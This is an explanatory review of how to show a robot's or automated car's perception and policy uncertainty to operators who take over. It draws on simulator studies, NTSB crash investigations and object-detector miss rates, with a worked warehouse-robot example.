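# Displaying a robot's perception and policy uncertainty to operators who take over

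## What the operator must find out at takeover

An autonomous robot or vehicle senses its surroundings, estimates its position and chooses its own movements. When it meets a situation it cannot handle, a human operator takes control, sometimes from the driving seat and sometimes from a remote desk. This moment is called the takeover. It often follows a takeover request, which is a signal such as a chime or a flashing icon, but operators also step in without a request when something looks wrong.

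Many of these machines also estimate how far their own outputs may be wrong. An object detector gives a score to each object it reports, and a positioning system estimates its own error. An uncertainty display shows the operator these figures, in the hope that someone who has just taken over will find the fault sooner. Whether this is likely to work depends on what the operator has to find out and how much time they have.

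### The time available

Most of the timing evidence comes from cars, and much of that from driving simulators. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the driver may read or watch a film, but must resume control when the system reaches its limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers and distinguishes takeover time from the time budget. Takeover time is the interval from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually take to be turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. The time budget is the time left before the car reaches the system's limit if it keeps its lane and speed.

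Takeover times are short on average but vary widely. An earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases by Zhang and colleagues, which the review relies on, found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distributions have a long tail of slow drivers, so a time budget based on the average gives some people too little time. Ten of the eleven experiments in the review's table tested at least one budget between 5 and 8 seconds. Seven seconds is the common choice, but it may be a poor one, since an early experiment with that budget found that drivers had little grasp of the scene around them. The budgets that researchers recommended range from 5 to 15 seconds.

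The time left after a driver takes over matters more for displays than the averages in the review do. Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from the recommended time budgets and got a mean remainder of 6.00 seconds, against a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Takeover time measures only the physical reaction, so a driver who brakes after 2.65 seconds may still not know why the system requested a takeover. The driver has to do most of the work of understanding the situation in the remaining six seconds, while also steering, before the car reaches the obstacle. An earlier request would give the driver more time, but drivers may take a very early one for a false alarm.

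These figures may not apply outside the simulator. Reports from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers in real cars, give a mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the research literature. The six-second figure also applies to moving vehicles, whereas the operator of a robot that has stopped in front of a shelf has as long as the order can wait, which may be minutes.

### Situation awareness

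Researchers describe what the operator lacks at that moment as situation awareness. The most widely used model, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the elements of the scene, comprehending them, and projecting what they will do next. *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, applies these levels to driving. For example, a driver might look up and perceive brake lights, comprehend that the lane ahead is closed, and project that the van on the left will cut in. IEEE's introductory guide, *Situational Awareness*, treats each level as depending on those below it. Kunze and colleagues call the levels ascending but not necessarily linear, which seems right for experienced people, who often know what is about to happen before they have taken in every detail.

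Operators' situation awareness tends to be low when the automation fails, only partly because of carelessness. The more reliable a system is, the more sense it makes for operators to attend to something else, and the less likely they are to be watching when it fails. Kunze and colleagues note that even an operator with well-placed trust and a sensible habit of checking will miss some failures. They also point out that a driver in an automated car can look at either the road or the interface's information about the state of the automation. An uncertainty display is part of that interface, so it competes with the road for the driver's visual attention.

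### Noticing, finding, choosing

For takeovers, it helps to divide the operator's task differently from Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The operator must notice that something is wrong, find which part of the machine failed, and choose an action. An operator can succeed at one step and fail at the next. For example, if low sun blinds a car's camera and the driver brakes hard at the takeover chime, the driver has noticed a problem. But a driver who hands control back to the car a minute later on the same stretch of road has not found out that the camera failed.

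An uncertainty display may help an operator notice a problem without helping them locate it or choose a response. A single gauge for the whole system, rising as fog thickens, might get a driver to look up before any takeover request arrives, but it doesn't show which component is in trouble. Kunze and colleagues, following Lee and See, use the term "specificity" for the degree to which a person's trust differs between the parts of a system. Separate readings for each part could in principle support specificity, but the operator would have more to read in the same few seconds. An operator who knows that the position estimate is poor must still decide whether to stop, reverse or carry on by hand, which depends on the traffic, the load and the rules of the site. The readings must also be calibrated to deserve belief, so that outputs given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

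### One robot, three faults

The robot's perception, localization and policy form a chain. Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects and their locations. Localization works out where the robot is on its map. The policy turns these results into movement. In newer robots this is often a learned policy, a neural network that maps sensor data, and often an instruction, to robot actions. Uncertainty can enter at any stage, and an error in one stage affects the later ones, so when the operator sees the arm or wheels do something odd, the cause may lie two stages earlier. Some learned policies go straight from camera image to arm movement, so there is no separate perception stage to inspect.

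A hypothetical warehouse robot has a wheeled base, one arm, and a camera on a mast. To fill an order, it must pick a carton from a specific place on a shelf. It drives to the shelf, stops without picking anything, and sends a takeover request to an operator at a desk. The operator can see the mast camera's picture but has no uncertainty display.

Suppose perception fails because light glares off the carton's tape. The detector returns nothing, so the arm has no target. The operator sees a motionless arm and a carton in plain view on the shelf.

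Or suppose the detector works, but the robot's position on its map is off by 0.4 m, about the width of a carton, and it has parked that much too far along the aisle. The robot looks where its map puts the ordered carton and finds the neighbouring one, whose label does not match the order. The operator sees a shelf, the right carton a little to one side, and a motionless arm. The camera picture does not show where the software places the robot.

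The detector may instead have found the carton and located it correctly, but the policy's training data included nothing like its packaging, a soft padded wrap instead of bare cardboard. The arm may have started to move once or twice before it stopped. The operator sees a shelf, a wrapped carton, and a motionless arm. Padded wrap is so ordinary to people that the operator may not consider it a possible cause.

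The operator sees nearly the same picture in each case, but the remedies differ. If perception missed the carton, the operator can outline it on the screen and let the robot continue. If the packaging is unfamiliar, the operator needs to control the pick manually. If the robot's position estimate is wrong, the operator needs to correct it before the robot drives anywhere. An operator can easily mistake this position error for another fault. For example, an operator who sees that the robot left a carton alone may outline it. The pick succeeds, but the robot then sets off with its position still 0.4 m wrong, towards the steel upright of the next rack.

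In this example, the operator already knows that something is wrong, because the robot has stopped and sent a request. A display would therefore be useful only if it helped the operator find the fault, and how well it did so would depend on the fault. A position estimate usually comes with an error figure that a designer could draw on a map, but a carton that the detector never reported has no score to display. If the robot carries on in that case, the result is a silent failure, which the system neither detects nor warns of.

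### Noisy data and missing experience

The glare and the strange packaging also involve different kinds of uncertainty. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gives definitions that much later work repeats: aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty in the model that enough data would explain away. Glare on tape is aleatoric because the pixels that should show the carton's edge carry no usable information. Packaging absent from the training data is epistemic. The position error could be either, since a wheel may have slipped on a wet floor or somebody may have moved the racks after the robot made its map. The kind of uncertainty alone therefore doesn't identify the part that failed.

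*Scalable Uncertainty for Computer Vision with Functional Variational Inference* (2020) points out that aleatoric uncertainty does not rise on inputs unlike the training data, so it cannot flag them. A display that used only aleatoric estimates could show no increase in uncertainty when the robot encounters the padded wrap.

The usual measure splits the total into two terms. Write $Y_\star$ for the outcome to predict, $D_n$ for the $n$ training examples, and $J$ for some hidden fact about the world on which the outcome depends:

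$$\mathbb{E}\,H(Y_\star \mid D_n) = \mathbb{E}\,H(Y_\star \mid J, D_n) + \mathbb{E}\,I(J; Y_\star \mid D_n)$$

The left side is the average uncertainty (entropy, $H$) that remains after training. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which would remain even if one knew $J$. The last term, the mutual information $I$, is the epistemic part, which is how much knowing $J$ would reduce the uncertainty.

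Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this measure and the phrase "explained away given enough data" can contradict each other. A warehouse example gives the rough idea of the proof. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether suction holds on padded wrap, and all its training examples are cardboard cartons whose outcomes have no bearing on that question. A million more cardboard picks would leave the odds even, so more of the same data cannot reduce the uncertainty, although all of it is epistemic by the formula. One attempt on padded wrap would settle the question. Letting the robot practise on its usual stock will therefore not cure the fault, but a single pick by hand might give the operator the missing information.

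The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also unclear on the aleatoric side. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that engineers can reduce supposedly irreducible noise by measuring something extra, as a second camera angle would do for the glare. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, shows that errors from a badly chosen type of model count as aleatoric under one school's definition but not under another's. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can mislead too. Engineers often train several networks and measure how far they disagree. Young proves that under some training regimes this disagreement shrinks to zero while the real epistemic uncertainty does not, so a gauge labeled "epistemic" may reflect how the networks were trained.

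### What remote staff see today

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that work on driverless road vehicles, and their replies describe what their remote staff do. Most of this work stops short of takeover, because the vehicle keeps control and the person advises. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, limits its specialists to information and advice. At Motional the car sends context and a proposed plan, and an agent with access to the exterior cameras and sensors approves the plan or suggests another. Zoox has a tool that shows staff what the driving system sees and hears and which actions it intends to take. Tesla's operators may drive the car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty for 3,000 vehicles; they answer specific requests and do not watch continuously.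 Nuro describes help when a vehicle "encounters uncertainty or unusual situations", but none of the seven letters, nor Waymo's post, mentions showing staff a confidence figure or any other measure of uncertainty. This omission is weak evidence about what the screens actually show, since several companies withheld operational detail as proprietary. All seven also declined to disclose how often staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

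One exchange between a car and a remote agent is public word for word. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport safety investigator, describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus without a crash. The question narrowed the problem to a single point of perception, so the agent only had to read the picture, but misread it. The account gives no figure for how strongly the car's software favoured "yes", and no way to tell whether such a figure would have made the agent look again.

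## Deciding whether to show uncertainty: what the takeover experiments found

The closest evidence on whether a confidence figure would have helped the agent in Michigan comes from simulator experiments. Researchers showed some drivers or pilots a reading of the automation's uncertainty, withheld it from others, and then made the automation fail. Most of these experiments support showing the reading. But the researchers mainly measured how safely people recovered from the failure, and almost never checked whether people understood what had gone wrong.

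### Safer takeovers in simulated cars

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, had drivers do other tasks while riding in a simulated, highly automated car. Some drivers saw a stylised face with a doubtful expression in the instrument cluster when the automation was uncertain, and the rest had no such symbol. Every driver used both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation. When it failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision, the time left before impact if both vehicles keep their current speed and course. They also seemed to have better situation awareness and to understand better that the automation could fail. They still gave it higher trust ratings than the other group did, perhaps because they could anticipate when it might fail.

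In the same year, Helldin and colleagues tested 59 drivers in simulated snow, some of whom had a display that showed seven levels of uncertainty as seven bars. Kunze (2019) reviews this work in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, and reports that the drivers with the bars could look away from the road for longer than the others and still took over faster.

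*Automation Transparency*, by Kunze and colleagues, reports the fullest numbers. In their experiment, 34 drivers sat in a mock-up Land Rover cockpit facing three screens. The simulated car drove itself along a two-lane British motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while the driver worked on a tablet, searching one picture after another for a target. For half the drivers, the instrument cluster also displayed the car's uncertainty as a beating heart with its rate printed beside it. The display turned red for half a second whenever the rate went up. Near the end, in the thickest fog, the car requested a takeover seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle. Another car was passing on the right, so a driver who swerved without looking risked a second collision.

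The heart rate depended only on the fog. If $v$ is the visibility in metres, from 91.44 in thick fog to 1,005.84 in more or less clear air, the rate in beats per minute was

$$h(v) = 140 - 90 \cdot \frac{v - 91.44}{914.4}$$

The drive used four visibility levels, which gave readings of 140, 110, 80 and 50.

| Measure | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
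| Maximum sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Takeover time | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Correct answers about the traffic, midway through the drive | 68% | 49% |
| Perceived effort, on a seven-point scale | 5.5 | 3.7 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in takeover time. Minimum time to collision is the lowest time to collision reached during the manoeuvre, so the drivers with the heartbeat had 1.1 seconds more at the most critical moment. A car at 70 mph covers about 35 m in that time. The drivers with the heartbeat also swerved less sharply.

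The collision result comes from one failure per driver, and the evidence isn't overwhelming (p = 0.032). To measure awareness, the researchers froze the simulation midway through the drive, blanked the screens and asked each of the 34 drivers four questions about the scene. Their significance test treats the 136 answers as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the already modest p = 0.037 suggests. Everyone also drove through the same sequence of fog, with the worst at or near the end, so the order may have affected the results.

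### What changed before the takeover request

The drivers with the heartbeat were not significantly quicker to touch the controls. Even if the 0.27-second difference is real, it is only a quarter of the margin they gained. Most of the gain probably came from what they did before the takeover request.

The eye-tracking data support this. Kunze and colleagues compared the last 40 seconds before the request, when the fog was thick, with the preceding 40 seconds, when it was clear. Among drivers with the display, the share of time spent looking at the road rose by about 22 percentage points, and the share spent looking at the tablet fell by the same amount. The other drivers divided their attention much as before. Although they could see the fog through the windscreen and the experimenters had told them that the automation could fail, their trust ratings and their work on the tablet did not vary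 with the visibility.

The display therefore helped drivers connect the weather with the automation, though it told them nothing new about the weather itself. People who have never used a self-driving car may not make that connection on their own. When the uncertainty reading goes up, drivers probably trust the car less and look at the road, so they already know where the other vehicles are when the takeover request comes.

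An ordinary early warning might have had the same effect. The drivers without the heartbeat display had no notice until seven seconds before the collision, whereas the others had a display that flashed red and then stayed at its maximum for 40 seconds. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of an uncertainty reading from the value of any early prompt to watch the road. The drivers' trust and their pace on the tablet rose step by step as visibility improved, which is some evidence that they used the intermediate levels. But the only takeover came at the highest reading, so it is unknown whether the intermediate levels made it any safer.

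Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, gets closer to separating the two. In a driving simulator, Hopkins compared a continuous display of the automation's reliability, a takeover request six seconds before the failure, and no display. Some failures were predictable from cues outside the car, and others were not. Either display was better than none. For predictable failures, drivers appeared to take over sooner and better with the reliability display than with the request. This fits the idea that the reliability display works by getting drivers to look at the road, because looking up helps most when there is a cue to see. However, a continuous display can also change well before the six-second mark, so earlier warning could also explain the difference.

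In Helldin's study, the drivers who took over faster had spent less time watching the road. That can still fit this account, because a driver can watch the road less over a whole trip and still watch it at the right moments if the display marks those moments well. The heartbeat display did not free drivers' attention in this way. Even when the reading was at its lowest, they solved fewer search tasks than the other group because they kept glancing at the display to see whether it had changed.

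This checking is the main drawback. In the period before the request, the heartbeat took about 12% of drivers' gaze. Drivers complained in interviews about having to keep an eye on it, although they reported no more frustration than the other group. Kunze and colleagues reasonably count time spent looking at the display as time off the road, but in the thick fog drivers took that time from the tablet and still watched the road more than before. A remote operator with no tablet task would have to take it from the camera picture. It is unclear whether anyone would keep checking for months when the reading hardly ever changes. An earlier simulator study, which the same researchers cite, found that people who monitor such displays for long periods start to miss changes. Kunze later moved the reading into a strip of light and a vibrating seat, partly to reduce the glances.

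### Getting clear of the obstacle and finding the fault

None of this shows that the heartbeat drivers understood the failure any better. They had to brake or steer around a stopped car whatever had gone wrong inside the automation, and they could do that perfectly without knowing whether the fog had blinded a sensor or the software had misjudged a distance. The awareness questions don't show it either, because they were about the driving environment and the drivers answered them before anything had failed.

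These experiments are fairly good evidence that a display helps with one of the operator's three steps, noticing trouble early. An earlier alert would be of little use to the warehouse robot's operator, because the robot has already stopped and sent a request. It might be more useful to someone who watches ten robots at once and has to decide which camera to open, but none of these experiments tested that.

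*Towards Trustworthy Automation* (Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared showing drivers the car's confidence with showing them where a hazard was. Ten drivers watched videos in a simulator until the car gave them five seconds' notice of a handover. The car handed over because it had reached the end of its known route, because there was an obstacle such as roadworks, or because a nearby vehicle was behaving oddly. Each driver tried five interfaces. The plainest showed the speed, who was in control and a countdown. Another added the car's confidence as a smiling, neutral or frowning face. Two more showed where the hazard was, one with a generic warning sign and one with an icon for the specific hazard. The last combined the specific icon with the face.

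The specific icon did best overall. Drivers who saw it found the reason for the handover fastest, by the researchers' measure, and generally stayed closer to the path an expert would have driven after taking over. The face came fourth of the five interfaces. When a vehicle nearby was behaving oddly, drivers used the brake and accelerator more with the face alone than with the other interfaces. Adding the face to the specific icon seems to have made results slightly worse than showing the icon alone, which Rezvani and colleagues attribute to clutter.

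It is less clear how bad the face was. Rezvani and colleagues call its effect adverse, yet they rank it above the plain interface overall. They studied only ten drivers and report no statistical tests.

Their measure of search time comes closer to measuring diagnosis than anything else in the driving studies. It runs from the warning until the driver looks ahead and their eyes settle. But settled eyes don't prove that a driver has found the cause of the takeover, and nobody asked the drivers to name it. The cause was also outside the car. A roadworks icon explains why the car is handing over control, but the car can only show it if its software has already recognised the roadworks. If the warehouse robot's detector never reports the carton, the robot has no icon to show. The icon beat the face in cases where the car had already recognised the cause, and those aren't the hard cases for a person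 taking over.

An alternative is to show uncertainty separately for each part of the machine, and there is some reason to think people need this. In an experiment by Keller and Rice, which Kunze reviews, 36 people watched two gauges, each with an automated aid that warned of bad values. One aid was always right, while the other, for some participants, was right only 70% or 85% of the time. People monitored the two gauges about equally well, as though they had blended the reliability of the aids into a single figure. In a later experiment with eight gauges, where people knew how reliable each aid was, the blending was weaker but didn't disappear. An operator with a single reading for a whole robot might similarly come to doubt its good position estimate because its detector is performing poorly.

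Kunze tested two uncertainty displays on 20 drivers. One had a single icon for the whole system, and the other had one icon for steering and another for speed and distance. An icon turned from blue to red and shook when uncertainty rose. Each driver made one drive of about ten minutes with each display, and their only task was to watch the car and step in if necessary. The car made no takeover requests. On one drive, it didn't brake for the vehicle ahead on a straight road in fog. On the other, it didn't steer properly into a gentle bend where the lane markings had faded. Each failure left four seconds before a collision.

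Overall, separate icons made no significant difference to how well drivers took over. About half the drivers preferred them, and the others preferred the single icon or couldn't decide. Workload was a common concern. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) published the experiment separately as *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving* and found that less experienced drivers benefited most from separate icons.

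This result doesn't show that people can't use separate readings, because the drivers had only one response to make. The experimenters had told them that if either function failed the whole system would shut down, so they would have to take over both steering and speed whichever icon turned red. They could also see that the car wasn't slowing or turning. The warehouse operator has to choose between drawing an outline, correcting a position and picking by hand, depending on the fault. A null result from 20 drivers would be weak evidence in any case.

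The same gap appears in work by Large and colleagues, which Kunze also describes. Drivers made a simulated 30-minute commute on five consecutive days, with an emergency takeover on the fourth. One group had a display showing the status of each of the car's sensors in green, amber or red. This group was ready to drive sooner, with "ready" defined as having looked at the road and put at least one hand on the wheel. A per-sensor display is well suited to finding a fault, but a driver can be ready in this sense without knowing which sensor went red.

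### Pilots who changed their minds

The best evidence that showing uncertainty can help someone correct a mistaken diagnosis comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a motion simulator. A decision aid based on a neural network helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw its current confidence, updated continually. Kunze describes this display as a line graph that also showed the trend over time.

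The pilots with the updated figure had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work. Ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane call for nearly opposite recoveries, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is may need to do just that. A reversal suggests that the pilot has changed their mind about the ice's location. Some pilots may have tried the opposite only because their first response was failing, but this may still have helped them recover.

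Practice may partly explain why a confidence figure did this for pilots when a heart rate seems only to have made drivers look up. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with the aid, while each driver shown the heart rate experienced only one failure. The pilots were also professionals. But what the figure referred to probably matters more than either. The heart rate described the whole car, so a driver could respond only by watching more closely. The pilots' figure belonged to an aid with one job, and they could use it to decide whether to believe the aid's latest advice. A figure beside the question about the school bus would have been like the pilots' figure, because it would have referred to one claim that the agent could check against the picture.

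### Readings that the experimenters controlled

In the heartbeat study, the reading was never wrong because its formula has no error term. Thicker fog always meant a faster displayed heartbeat, and the one failure came when the heartbeat was at its fastest. The other driving studies worked in much the same way. Kunze turned the steering icon red on the drive where the steering would fail. Rezvani and colleagues matched the face to the scenario, and Hopkins fixed a reliability level in advance for each failure. Beller and Helldin each showed a single figure for a whole simulated system, and that figure almost certainly came from the experimenters' script. Only the pilots' decision aid, which used a neural network, resembles a learned model.

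To study how people respond to uncertainty, researchers have to keep the quality of the estimate from affecting the results. But their findings then describe what people do with a trustworthy estimate, which a learned model may not provide.

If the warehouse robot's policy stays confident when it meets the padded wrap, an operator who has come to rely on the uncertainty reading has less reason to look than one with no display. The heartbeat results hint at how this could happen, since drivers did more on the tablet as the reading fell. But they never became as absorbed in the tablet as the group without the display, so a falsely low reading might not have left them worse off than that group. Helldin's drivers, who looked away for longer, would have been more exposed to such an error.

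The fog also helped drivers a lot, in ways that a learned model's uncertainty may not. It was thickest for 40 seconds before the request, which is plenty of time to put down a tablet and study the traffic. A detector's uncertainty might rise only when an object comes into range, a few seconds before the car has to act. Drivers who doubted the heartbeat could also look through the windscreen and see why it had gone up. Operators couldn't check uncertainty about padded wrap this way, because the wrap looks ordinary.

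People also tend to ignore an alarm after enough false ones. A driver has little chance to learn to do this in 20 minutes in a simulator, but a robot that handles thousands of cartons could show a high uncertainty reading many times a day and still complete most of those picks without trouble. Under those conditions, the heartbeat drivers' habit of looking up might not last a week.

An earlier icing study, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested how accurate and inaccurate information affected 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's icing status, and nine had a display of commands. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was inaccurate, pilots with a display did worse than those with no aid, and the commands did more harm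 than the status display.

The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment could discount poor advice because they saw a confidence figure with it. No participant in these experiments is known to have seen wrong advice with a high confidence figure, which is what an overconfident model produces. The 1.1 seconds that drivers gained in the fog are not a reason to expect a similar benefit from showing a robot's uncertainty readings until someone has compared those readings with the robot's actual mistakes.

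## Detection confidence and the objects a detector misses

A designer can easily show an object detector's confidence scores on the operator's screen. But an object the detector missed has no box or score on the screen, even if it is the reason the robot stopped or failed to stop.

### From candidate boxes to the screen

A detector starts with far more boxes than there are objects. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces the steps inside two well-known designs, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. Both use a network to turn the pixels into maps of visual features. RetinaNet then considers every box in a dense grid, or 163,206 boxes for a picture of 640 by 480 pixels. Faster R-CNN first rates each box for "objectness", the likelihood that it holds any object, and keeps the best 1,000.

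The detector next adjusts the edges of each box to fit whatever is inside, and scores the contents against every class it knows, plus one class for background. Boxes in which no object class reaches a fixed threshold disappear. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so a last step, called non-maximum suppression, goes through the boxes of each class from the highest score down and deletes any that overlap heavily with a better-scoring one. The usual measure of overlap between boxes $A$ and $B$ is intersection over union,

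$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(A\cap B)}{\mathrm{area}(A\cup B)}$$

and the usual limit is 0.5. Only the boxes left after this step reach the screen.

Suppose the warehouse robot's detector knows two classes, cartons and plastic totes, and has a threshold of 0.50. Four of its candidate boxes might score like this:

| Candidate box | Carton | Tote | Background | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
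| Plain carton | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | "carton 93%" |
| The same carton, box slightly shifted | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | nothing (duplicate) |
| Carton with a plastic lid | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.05 | "carton 56%" |
| Carton with glare on its tape | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.47 | nothing (below threshold) |

The 56% is useful to an operator, because it marks a doubtful class. It would be more useful with the runner-up beside it, since "carton 56%, tote 39%" explains what the doubt is about. (All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated, which somebody would have to check.)

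The carton with the glare scored only 0.11 less than the one with the lid, but it isn't shown on the screen. The 50% threshold hides the detections with the lowest confidence. An operator who sees only scores between 56% and 93% could easily conclude that the detector has found everything on the shelf.

The score also refers to the class and is a poor guide to whether the box is in the right place. Miller and colleagues found cases where a badly placed box scored higher than a well-placed one around the same object, so suppression deleted the good box. The operator would then see a label with a high score on a box that the arm can't use.

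### A label that keeps changing

Detectors run many times a second, and their scores vary from frame to frame. If the display threshold is 0.5 and the carton in the glare scores 0.45, then 0.52, then 0.48, its box blinks on and off. A label can also switch between classes while the score stays high, and then the switch is the only sign of trouble.

This kind of instability preceded the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how an Uber test car's software classified a woman pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph with one trained operator in the driver's seat.

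| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

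The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her past positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It treated her as a stationary object or as traffic moving along the road.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres, and relied on the operator to step in. But the software did not alert her when that second began. The chime sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it.

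A tablet on the centre console showed the operator the route and the car's movement, and let her tag unusual events. According to the NTSB, it showed nothing that needed her input in the last 19 minutes of the drive. The investigators don't mention detected objects, labels or confidence figures in their description of the tablet.

A display of the changing labels probably would not have saved the pedestrian, because the operator wasn't watching the road and there is little reason to think she would have watched a screen. From six seconds before impact until about one second before, she was looking down towards the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

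A sound might have reached the operator. A chime set to go off at the third change of label would have sounded 3.8 seconds before impact, and the average takeover time in the car studies is about 2.7 seconds. But that setting is chosen in hindsight, and labels on bushes and parked cars may change repeatedly too. Without a count of those changes on ordinary drives, nobody can say whether the chime would sound once a week or every few minutes. Uber added the silent second because it worried about false alarms.

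### Objects with no box

The Tempe car detected something, but detectors also miss many objects outright, at rates that depend heavily on the pictures. With a threshold of 0.30, Miller and colleagues' two detectors missed 29% and 33% of the objects in COCO, a standard benchmark. They missed 38% and 49% in pictures from a humanoid robot as a person turned objects about in front of it. In pictures from a fleet of robots that explored tunnels under one human supervisor, detectors trained for the job missed about 17%.

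These are rates per picture, and a moving robot gets many views of the same object, so it should miss fewer objects altogether. An operator would also see a box around some of the missed objects, because an object counts as missed if its box has the wrong class. Wrong classes were the main problem in the humanoid robot's pictures, where the objects appeared at odd angles. In the tunnels, though, 83% to 95% of the misses were like the carton in the glare, where the detector had a well-placed box internally but no class reached the threshold. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026), which detects drones with a camera that records changes in brightness, shows a similar pattern. Of the 15,215 drones it missed, 67.6% had a matching box that scored too low, and only 2.0% had no overlapping box at any score.

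So a detector has often computed something about an object that it fails to report, but the rest of the machine receives none of this information. *TRIM* (2026), a study of detectors that use laser scans, gives the example of a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. If the detector misses the pedestrian, nothing signals the failure, and the confidence figures for everything else in the scene may still be high.

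How much an operator should read into an empty space on the screen depends on how often the detector misses things. Let $p$ be the chance that the ordered carton is in its place, $m$ the chance that the detector misses a carton that is there, and $f$ the chance that it reports one in an empty place. Then

$$P(\text{carton} \mid \text{no box}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If stock records are right 95% of the time and the detector has a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-report rate, there is a 66% chance that the carton is there even when the screen shows nothing. If glare raises the miss rate to 30%, the chance is 85%. An operator who assumes the shelf is empty because the screen shows no carton will usually be wrong.

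The scores on the screen don't supply $m$. In *SAFARI* (2026), a study of an inspection robot that searches for litter and other objects, the detector gives a confidence for each object it finds but no estimate of how often it finds nothing when an object is present.

### Drawing what the detector left out

The interface could also draw the weaker candidates, perhaps as faint outlines. With a second threshold at 0.40, the carton in the glare would reappear, and the robot could carry on if the operator confirmed it with a click.

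Lowering the confidence threshold to show missed objects also clutters the display. In *SparseVoxelDet*, false detections outnumber correct ones towards the bottom of the confidence scale, where most of the missed drones also are. On the warehouse shelf, a threshold of 0.30 might bring back one missed carton along with nine outlines around shadows, labels and gaps. An operator with minutes to spare has time to check all ten outlines, unlike a driver with six seconds. In the warehouse, a designer could reduce the number by drawing only the candidates near the carton's expected location in the order. This works as long as the robot's position estimate is accurate, but an error of 0.4 m would make the filter pick out the neighbouring carton.

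Miller and colleagues suggest looking instead for areas with high objectness but no reported object. They observe that whenever Faster R-CNN mistook an object for background, the objectness stage had worked. This follows from the definition of that type of miss, which requires a box around the object to have survived the objectness stage. It doesn't show how many of the other surviving boxes contain nothing, and with 1,000 boxes per picture, most must be empty. A warning based on objectness would therefore need its own threshold, with the same trade-off.

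Another approach is to mark the areas that the robot has sensed poorly, rather than individual objects. *SAFARI* does something similar for the robot's own use. The robot gives less weight to "nothing found" in places where an object of the expected size would have looked too small to detect. When the robot expected objects of 1.2 m instead of 0.2 m, its path was 21.4% shorter, but it missed some of the smaller litter. A display could shade the operator's map by the same rule. However, the study lists causes of misses other than distance, including lens flare, poor contrast and transparent objects, so a nearby carton with glare on its tape might sit in an area that the map shows as well covered.

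A display would be less crowded if it marked only the areas where a missed object would change the robot's next action. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) finds these areas by inserting imaginary objects into the scene and checking where they would change the planner's output. A detector then examines those areas again. In one recorded street scene, the first pass missed a car parked partly in the lane with a person at its open trunk, and the planner maintained speed. The second pass found the car, and the planner slowed down. The method does not involve an operator, but a designer could use the same calculation to choose which apparently empty areas an operator should check.

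Some researchers train a separate monitor to predict whether the detector has missed something. *LFA* (2026), for example, trains one on pictures labelled by whether the detector missed at least one object. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare the internal features of YOLOv8, a common detector, with those of a large general-purpose vision network, and reject the picture if the two disagree. YOLOv8 on its own found 64.3% of the people in COCO pictures at a threshold of 0.5, and 84.5% of those in the pictures the monitor accepted.

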